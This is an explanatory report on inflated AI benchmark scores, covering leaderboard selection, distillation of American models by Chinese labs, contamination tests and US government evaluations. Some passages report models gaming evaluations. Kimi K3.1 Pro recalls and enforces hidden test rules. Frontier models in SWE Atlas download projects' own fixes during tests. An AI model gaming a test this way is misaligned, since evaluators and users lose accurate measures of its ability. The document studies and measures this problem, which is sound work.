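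In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million contests on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model. The researchers found that the site let a few companies test versions privately and withdraw the ones they didn't want to publish. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025, and Google had ten. The researchers found none from academic labs.

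To measure the effect, the team entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other companies' models ranked between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points above their true level through luck alone. Two versions that differed slightly in their training scored 38 points apart. The paper's simulations are less useful for estimating the size of the gain, because its summary reports about 100 points from testing ten versions, while its main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

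Meta did more than pick the luckiest of several versions. According to the little-known news site Skila AI, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for chat ranked second on the leaderboard, and the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

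Companies with more models on the leaderboard also collect more of its users' prompts, which they could use for training. Singh and colleagues trained one model without Arena data and another with Arena data as 70% of its training mixture. The first won 23.5% of contests on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, and the second won 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. If the big companies trained on their share, American closed models would have gained the most, and the leaderboard would make Chinese open models look further behind than they are.

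The same selection effect can occur on ordinary benchmarks. AIME has only 30 questions, and Robert and Qader report that two runs of the same model can differ by up to 15 points. One training method they reviewed scored 43.9% on the 2025 exam at the point in training its developers chose as best, but 41.1% at the end of training.

### How labs use distillation now

Labs now use a teacher's answers mainly as starting data. They first train the student on these answers so that it can solve enough problems to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, which then trains it on its own attempts. The starting data saves time but is not essential. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, although the result was less polished.

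In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert argues that there is a limit to what a lab can copy, because most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, which the student model has to do itself. Copying is also unreliable, as researchers have often found that training on a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. But a student can also overtake its teacher. Lambert points out that Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and says that much of this came from training it on Opus outputs.

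Labs can also use a teacher model during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, and that labs sometimes collect outputs to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. The student still learns from its own attempts, but Claude's outputs help determine which tasks it practises and which attempts are rewarded. If those tasks resemble a benchmark, distillation can inflate scores at this stage too.

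### Claims and denials about Chinese labs

Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on evidence such as internet addresses and account records. Most of the activity focused on coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

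Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. For the other two companies, he estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, enough to improve a model meaningfully and at least 1,000 times the largest amount in the 2023 imitation study. But he doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs' performance or that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag.

US security agencies consider distillation more important. In a joint warning on 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these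 companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports. They also said it had narrowed the performance gap, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. The narrower gap could reflect real capability gains, inflated scores or both.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. When American officials accused Moonshot in July of distilling Kimi K3, researchers objected that the officials had shown no evidence, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

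In late October the technology news site The Information reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relays the report, which cited people with direct knowledge. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has published server logs or training data to confirm it. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro beat Astra on one coding test, but the Russian article *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed this. Even if both claims are accurate, they don't establish whether K3.1 Pro is more capable than Astra or Moonshot prepared it for that test.

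Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot of sending some of their users' requests to Claude, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. If a company did this during a benchmark run on its own servers, the score would partly reflect Claude's performance. If the model is open-weight, evaluators can avoid this problem by running the weights themselves.

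### Do distilled models generalise worse?

Many people conclude from these claims that Chinese models' benchmark scores exaggerate their abilities. In an April 2026 memo, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", as Defense One (2026) reported. The argument depends on several premises, some much better supported than others.

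One premise is that labs query the teacher model on only some of its capabilities. Anthropic's account supports this, describing huge volumes of prompts concentrated in a few areas. However, the account covers only one teacher, and a Chinese lab may get data on other subjects from other sources.

The argument also assumes that a student improves mainly on the subjects covered by its distillation data. Gudibande and colleagues tested this and found that benchmark-like data raised the targeted score, while broad data did not. But they used weak base models, little data and no reinforcement learning, so their result may not hold for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters that is trained further with reinforcement learning.

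Another premise is that a model that learns only to continue a teacher's correct reasoning gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, so it can go astray once it makes one. Robert and Qader treat this as a known defect of imitation that reinforcement learning removes, since the model then trains on its own attempts, including the bad ones. The premise is a good reason to expect poor generalisation from a model that only imitates, but a weaker one for models trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning.

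The argument also depends on the teacher helping mainly with subjects that public benchmarks test. This is plausible, because coding and tool use dominate both the campaigns to distill Claude and the benchmarks that labs advertise. But customers also pay for those skills. Anthropic's account includes only one sample prompt, which approximates those it saw. The prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and doesn't look like a benchmark question.

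Finally, distillation inflates Chinese scores more than American ones only if American models don't have the same weakness. American labs also distil, usually from their own models, and the Sonnet example suggests that this can work very well. Copying a competitor's model may work less well because the copying lab sees only the model's text, whereas a lab distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. Lambert notes this difference but doesn't say that it makes models generalise worse.

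Even if all these premises are true, they imply only that a student is weaker than its teacher. The estimated lag is too short only if the student also does worse on held-out tests than the older American model it matches on public ones. A lab that prepares for benchmarks to win publicity, as Lambert suspects Chinese labs do, could also inflate its scores without distilling an American model.

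## Testing a model for inflated scores

An analyst can check whether a model's score is inflated by asking the model to reproduce test questions, testing it on rewritten questions, or testing it on new ones. Each method costs more than the one before. Comparing scores over time or across benchmarks can reuse published results but gives weaker evidence. Any of these tests has to cover both American and Chinese models, because inflation changes the estimated lag only if it differs between the two groups. Several recent studies covered only one group.

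### Recall tests

The simplest recall test gives the model the first part of a benchmark question and checks whether it writes the rest word for word. Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed about 55% of the problems exactly, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed only about 4%. From the same partial text, the Qwen model answered about half of the problems correctly. It completed none of the test problems published after Qwen2.5 came out. Qwen had therefore almost certainly trained on MATH-500, which may be why even training with random rewards can raise Qwen models' scores.

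A model can sometimes guess the rest of a formulaic question, so a few completions don't prove contamination. Llama's 4% gives a rough idea of how often that happens.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, avoided this problem by leaving the questions they were looking for out of the prompt. They tested base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash continued through HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, in the original order and reproduced a typing error.

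The team counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the correct answer, apart from differences in capitalisation and spacing. They checked 20 benchmarks and recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | GPQA-Main leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
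|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

When leaked questions count as wrong, ERNIE falls from first place to last. But the recalculated scores are too low to use as estimates of capability, because a model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. Comparing its results on leaked questions with its results on the rest gives a better estimate. On GPQA-Main, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, ERNIE's score falls from 59.2% to 32.8% after recalculation. Those figures imply that it solved about 76% of the leaked questions and 50% of the others. If it would otherwise have solved half of the leaked questions too, its score was inflated by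 about nine points, not 26. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same calculation gives about five points of inflation instead of 74.

This calculation assumes that the leaked questions were no easier than the others and that the researchers found every leak. They warn that finding no matches doesn't prove a model's training data is clean, so the true inflation could be higher.

The matching method can also produce false positives. All four models appeared to leak between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, including the two with few matches elsewhere. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model shown one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. Qin and colleagues reported these matches but did not treat them as evidence of contamination.

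Two of the four base models lost less than two points, so heavy contamination is not a general feature of Chinese models. The study included no American model, and the leading closed American labs don't release the base versions of their flagship models, so outsiders can't run the same test on them.

Testers have to check closed models by prompting the finished product. OpenAI did this in February 2026 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug fixes from open-source projects. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reports that the frontier models OpenAI tested, including its own, had seen some of the problems in training and could reproduce fixes or details of the tasks. A conference poster by Zheng, Lin and colleagues highlights one of OpenAI's examples, in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given only the identifier of a task from the Django web framework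 and wrote out the task's text and the reference fix. Gemini may have learned the fix from Django's public code history rather than from the benchmark, but its score on that task would be unreliable either way.

OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of these tests required details that were missing from the task description. A model that gets such details right may have seen the hidden tests or the reference fix, so these problems could serve as another recall test.

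Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) used similar reasoning to test Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Their technical report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, has not been peer-reviewed. According to Qin and colleagues, the report found that in 23.3% of attempts, K3.1 Pro's output included rules that exist only in the hidden tests, while the output of its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the testers edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule.

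Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in two ways. First they let the models work normally and had an automatic judge look for hidden rules in what the models wrote. K3.1 Pro stated at least one possible hidden rule on nine of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on one. Then they wrote the opening of each model's reasoning so that the model would continue by listing its instructions. This produced possible hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and six for Kimi K3.

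One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges, yet K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. A knowledgeable model might have guessed them, because harmony textbooks give standard vocal ranges. The automatic judge can also make mistakes. Kimi K3's six tasks suggest how often guesses and judging errors produce a match, and K3.1 Pro's rate was more than five times as high. A newer model may guess better, but guessing wouldn't explain why K3.1 Pro kept following a rule after the task contradicted it. These results make contamination likely, though they don't show whether the rules came from the tests themselves or from a teacher model's outputs. Qin and colleagues did not run either version on an American model.

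A model can pass every recall test and still have an inflated score, because training on reworded test questions leaves no exact text to find. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on reworded benchmark questions, and it matched GPT-4 on benchmarks such as MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Recall tests also miss benchmark-targeted training, which leaves the model no benchmark questions to recall.

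Recall can also help with tasks whose tests are hidden. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR, asks models to rebuild existing open-source programs without access to the source code. The models may have seen that code in training. The Decoder reports that the benchmark's makers ran initial tests, which suggested that memorisation did not dominate the results, but that they could not rule out that it contributed.

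### How large a drop must be

The tests that follow look for a lower score on unfamiliar questions, and a small benchmark can produce one by chance. On the 30-question AIME, one answer is worth 3.3 points. Suppose a model would solve 80% of such questions in the long run, and it takes two different 30-question exams. The standard error of the difference between its scores is

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the model's long-run success rate and n is the number of questions in each exam. With p = 0.8 and n = 30, this is 10.3 points. Differences of up to 1.96 standard errors, or 20.2 points, are within the usual 95% range for chance. A drop of six answers is 20 points, so the model would have to lose seven, or 23.3 points, before the analyst could treat the drop as more than luck.

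| Questions in each test | Drop needed if the model solves 80% | Drop needed if the model solves 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20.2 points | 25.3 points |
| 100 | 11.1 points | 13.9 points |
| 300 | 6.4 points | 8.0 points |
| 500 | 5.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 4.4 points |

Running the model many times on each exam averages out the randomness in its answers, which can be large. But one exam may still happen to contain more questions that suit the model.

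Estimating differential inflation takes even more data, because the analyst has to compare one model's drop with another's. If chance affects the two models independently, the range grows by a factor of √2, to about 29 points on a 30-question exam. If both models solve about 80% of the questions, detecting ten points of differential inflation would take about 250 questions in each test. Ten points would be enough to halve the lag in the earlier invented example.

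A smaller drop may still be real. Several small drops on different benchmarks can add up to good evidence, even if none would be convincing alone.

### Rewriting the questions

Rewriting a question changes the details that a model might remember while keeping the problem about as hard. In school mathematics, a tester can change the names and numbers and work out the new answer. In programming, the tester can change the starting code or one of the requirements. A lower score on the rewritten questions is a sign that the model relied on familiarity with the originals.

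The method also reduces the role of chance, because the model attempts both versions of each question. Suppose it takes 500 questions, fails 40 rewritten questions whose originals it solved, and solves 15 whose originals it failed, so its score drops by five points. The standard error depends only on the 55 questions whose results changed, and is √55/500, or 1.5 points. A drop above 2.9 points would therefore be larger than chance would usually produce. With two unrelated sets of 500 questions, that threshold would be 5.0 points.

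Lo and Lo (2026) applied this method to coding agents, which are models that work through a task with software tools. Their benchmark, MaxxBench, modifies 89 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the company Datacurve. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned, which limits contamination, according to Epoch AI. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or the starting code, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. The changes sharply lowered many agents' scores.

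Qin and colleagues reproduced the comparison with two Chinese models, running the original and modified tasks in the same software. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, a drop of 15.8 points.

If each of the 89 tasks had been run only once in each version and the two versions were unrelated, chance alone could have produced drops of about 12 to 13 points. The researchers ran the original tasks four times and the modified ones twice, and the two versions share most of their content, so the drops that chance could produce are probably smaller. Both models' drops are therefore probably real. The 2.5-point difference between them could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that one model's scores are more inflated than the other's.

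The drops could mean that the labs prepared their models for DeepSWE, or that the modified tasks were harder. An unusual naming rule adds another way to fail, and a model that overlooks it may be bad at following instructions, which is a real weakness but not a result of contamination. To separate these explanations, testers could run a model that finished training before DeepSWE appeared. If its score fell just as far, the changes made the tasks harder. Testing an American model of similar strength would show whether the drop was specific to the Chinese models. The reproduction included neither model.

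Rewritten questions can also fail to reveal inflation. If a lab generates thousands of practice questions by changing the numbers in benchmark problems, its model will do well on a test that only changes the numbers again. Deeper changes are more likely to expose this kind of preparation, but also more likely to change the difficulty of the questions.

### Fresh twins

A fresh twin is a new set of questions that matches the benchmark in subject, format and difficulty. Fresh twins are expensive to write, but they come closest to measuring inflation directly.

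The best-known example is GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write more than 1,000 new school mathematics problems without help from language models, then checked that these resembled GSM8K's problems in the share that people could solve, the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers.

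The clearest signs of inflation were in Western models. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The first version of the paper reported drops of up to 13 points, and a revised version up to eight. With more than 1,000 questions in each set, chance would explain a drop of only about three points. Many of the strongest models at the time showed little or no drop.

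The team also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's questions. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger score drops. This suggests memorisation is part of the cause, but the relationship was loose, so benchmark-targeted training or other practices may explain the rest.

A twin can give a false positive if it is harder than the original. Scale AI's matching makes this less likely for GSM1k, but few newer benchmarks have a twin as carefully matched. Analysts often compare an old benchmark with a newer one on the same subject instead. For example, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that top models solved about 23% of its public tasks, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Scale Labs designed the new benchmark to resist contamination, but it also chose more complex code and more varied tasks. The gap therefore reflects both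 inflation and greater difficulty, and the two scores alone aren't enough to separate them.

Twins can also underestimate inflation. GSM1k's problems have the same style as GSM8K's, so a model trained to handle that style will keep its advantage on both. Testers would have to present the same arithmetic in another form to see how much of the advantage carries over. Once published, a twin is useful for only a short time, because labs can train on it too. A private twin can still leak, as some ARC-AGI tasks did.

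### Comparisons over time

Some benchmarks add new questions regularly, and competitions set new ones every year. An analyst can sort these questions by date and compare a model's results on those published before and after its training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. A sudden fall at the cutoff suggests contamination. The Qwen model's exact completions fell from 55% to zero in this comparison. The analyst can also apply the method to ordinary scores.

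Newer questions may be harder or cover subjects the model had less chance to learn. A reference model whose training ended before any of the questions appeared can help measure these effects. Suppose model X scores 80% on the old questions and 65% on the new ones, while the reference model scores 60% and 52%. The reference model's eight-point drop can't be due to contamination, so it roughly measures the extra difficulty. That leaves about seven points of X's 15-point drop as possible inflation.

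Cutoff dates can also be misleading. A developer may report the cutoff for the first stage of training but add newer practice problems later, so questions the analyst treats as new may be contaminated. A question may also be older than its date suggests, because competition organisers sometimes reuse old problems.

Some models look up answers during the test. *SWE Atlas* is Scale Labs' benchmark of programming tasks in existing open-source projects. Scale Labs found that frontier models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started downloading the projects' own fixes, and it changed the dataset in July 2026 to prevent this. Looking up fixes raises scores only on problems already solved in public, so it could create a gap between old and new questions even if the models had not trained on the old ones. Both models are American, so a test that allows this could make the US lead look larger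 than it is.

Liang and colleagues built ArxivRoll, a system that automatically turns passages from papers recently posted to the preprint server arXiv into three kinds of multiple-choice question. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, choose the sentences missing from a passage, or choose the passage that comes next. They plan to make a new set of questions every six months, use it once as a private benchmark, then publish and retire it.

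Liang and colleagues compare a model's score on a public benchmark, P, with its score on a private one in the same field, C. For each pair of benchmarks they calculate

2(P − C)/(P + C)

and average the results. They call this the rugged score. A model that scores 80% in public and 60% in private gets 0.29, and a model that scores equally on both gets zero.

The difficulty of the two tests affects this number as much as inflation does. A public mathematics test and a private test that involves reordering sentences from mathematics papers require different skills, so a score of 0.29 is hard to interpret for a single model. The score is more useful for comparing models on the same pair of tests, because the difference in difficulty affects all of them. If an American and a Chinese model had similar public scores and very different rugged scores, that would be evidence that their public scores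 were inflated by different amounts, or that the models differed in their skill at reading papers.

The generated questions seem to measure something consistent. The team made 32 versions of the computer science questions from the same papers and tested Meta's Llama 3 8B on each. Its scores varied by about 2.5 points, with a standard deviation below one point. Model rankings on the three kinds of question also correlated with rankings on Chatbot Arena, with coefficients between 0.61 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team chose Arena because they considered it relatively hard to manipulate, though Singh and colleagues' findings cast doubt on that.

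Liang and colleagues propose a second rugged score, which measures how much a model's results vary across private benchmarks. They interpret large variation as a sign that a lab has overtrained its model in some fields. That interpretation is doubtful, because a model that is genuinely better at physics than economics would also have uneven scores.

### Cross-benchmark checks

Cross-benchmark checks don't require new test questions. The analyst uses many models' published scores to predict how well a model should do on one benchmark given its score on another, then looks for models that do much better than predicted.

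Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used this method to test for inflated scores on AIME 2025. All their models came out after MATH-500 did, so any of them could have trained on it, but only models released after 6 February 2025 could have trained on AIME 2025. They fitted the equation

logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after AIME 2025, otherwise 0)

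where logit converts a score to log-odds. If γ is positive, the later models do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict.

With 90 models, γ was positive but its p-value was 0.15, so a shift at least that large would appear about 15% of the time if there were no real difference. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of inflation but could not rule out a modest effect. The calculation pools all the models, so it doesn't test whether scores are inflated by different amounts in Chinese and American models. An analyst could test this by estimating γ separately for each group and comparing the two values.

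Contamination of MATH-500 could hide the effect. If Chinese models had been trained on both tests, their high MATH-500 scores would lead the equation to predict high AIME scores, and the inflated AIME scores would look normal. New training methods could cause the opposite error, because reasoning models may gain more on AIME than on the easier MATH-500, which would raise γ without any contamination.

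For single models, the predictions are usually too imprecise to detect moderate inflation. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, a single-author preprint, compared scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond for 34 models from ten labs. The relationship was

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

with a 95% prediction interval of 16.2 points on either side. Frontier labs reported most of the scores themselves, and SWE-bench Verified is one of the benchmarks on which OpenAI found contamination, so some of the scatter may itself be inflation.

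Some of the gap between actual and predicted scores also reflects what labs choose to work on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13.1 points lower on GPQA than its coding score predicted, and Anthropic's models averaged 6.9 points below prediction, the lowest of any lab. Amin attributes this to an emphasis on coding, although the same pattern would make Anthropic the first suspect in a search for inflated coding scores. Google's models averaged 5.5 points above prediction and DeepSeek's 1.9 above. DeepSeek's models went from 11.2 points above with V2.5 to 4.7 below with V3.2. A lab that shifts its attention to coding will produce this pattern whether or not it has trained on the benchmark.

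Test settings can shift a model's position by a similar amount. Amin found that giving GPT-5.4 more computing power to answer questions raised it by 7.8 points relative to the line, with no change to its training. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that developers often publish coding scores with little information about the prompts, tools and software they used. He writes that published scores alone might lead a reader to conclude that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better at coding than GPT-6. When a cross-benchmark check mixes scores from different setups, this kind of difference can look like inflation, so the analyst should use results from a single evaluator wherever possible.

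## The US government's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, runs Chinese and American models on the same benchmarks and controls the software and budgets they work with. Its reports therefore avoid two problems with the tests above, which often covered only one country's models or mixed scores from different set-ups. CAISI also keeps one of its benchmarks private.

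CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. CAISI is the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing and research. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

### The 2025 reports

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published results for three DeepSeek models: R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI's summary did not estimate the lag in months.

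CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. In its December report, CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of the tested models solved.

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
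| CVE-Bench | cyber | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | cyber | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | knowledge | 87.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

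CAISI again did not estimate the lag, but its scores put some limits on it. On the first three benchmarks, where a model works as an agent with software tools, K2 Thinking scored below Opus 4, which Anthropic had released more than five months earlier. On SMT 2025, a set of competition problems, it matched GPT-5, which was three months old. K2 Thinking was therefore closer to the frontier on exam questions than on agent work, and this difference appeared on public benchmarks such as Cybench and SWE-bench Verified.

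### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, a week after DeepSeek released the model. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and says it committed to the whole suite in advance, so it could not pick benchmarks based on the results. It ran V4 Pro's weights on cloud servers it controlled, with the settings DeepSeek recommends.

Two of the nine benchmarks, the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 and CAISI's own PortBench, were held out. In PortBench, models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. A model's score is the highest share of hidden test cases that its version passes, so a partly working program earns partial credit. Each model had a budget of a million tokens, with repeated input counted at a small fraction of its length.

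| Benchmark | Field | Status | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | cyber | public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | software | public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | software | private | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | science | public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | science | public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
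| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract reasoning | semi-private | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | public | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | public | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | public | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| **Fitted ability** | | | **1260** | **999** | **749** | **800** |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by seven points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench, though both benchmarks test software engineering. It trailed by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2. In science and mathematics it was level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead.

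The last row comes from an item response model that CAISI fitted to 16 benchmarks and 35 models, weighting each field equally. A 400-point lead on its scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means about 14 times V4 Pro's odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The two-month estimate comes from the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, on which V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On CAISI's suite, V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

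The six-month difference is not a reliable measure of how much inflation had shortened the estimated lag. CAISI reported that V4 Pro did worse on some benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report, naming PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard hacking challenges, is public. A developer may also leave a benchmark out of its launch report because its model did badly on it, even if it did not train the model on the benchmarks it included.

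Epoch AI's index is a partial check on CAISI's estimate, because CAISI's private tasks cannot have influenced it. Its September scores also match V4 Pro to GPT-5, a lag of 8.5 months. An analyst could therefore have reached roughly CAISI's estimate without PortBench, which suggests that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates.

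Random error in the fit matters much less. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's ability at 800, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the US frontier rose by 460 points in the roughly eight and a half months between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, it gained about 54 points a month, so 28 points equal about half a month of progress.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The company wrote that, at similar token usage, the model's coding capability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic released both of those models after Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Z.ai's claim therefore implies a lag of less than four and a half months, and probably closer to two, since Anthropic released two models in that period.

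CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, so the lag was 6.1 months. In cybersecurity, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which gives a lag of about four months.

The overall lag isn't quite comparable to Z.ai's claim, which was about coding. CAISI's direct test of coding was PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%. Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Z.ai's comparison, had scored 60% on it in the May evaluation. GLM-5.2 came much closer on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 75.3% to Opus 4.6's 79%.

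GLM-5.2 therefore looks weaker on the private software benchmark than on the public one. But whether its public score is more inflated than American models' scores depends on which American model is used for comparison. The table gives each American model's lead over GLM-5.2 in log-odds, calculated from CAISI's scores.

| US model | SWE-bench Verified | Lead over GLM-5.2 | PortBench | Lead over GLM-5.2 |
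|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 0.80 | 60.7% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0.34 | 78.0% | 1.60 |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 1.04 | 80.1% | 1.73 |

GLM-5.2 is slightly behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark and far behind it on the private one, which is the pattern that differential inflation would produce. It is equally far behind Opus 4.8 on both. CAISI's standard errors imply an uncertainty of about ±0.6 in the difference between a US model's public and private leads over GLM-5.2. The difference for GPT-5.5 is therefore too large to be chance, but the results for Opus 4.8 don't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

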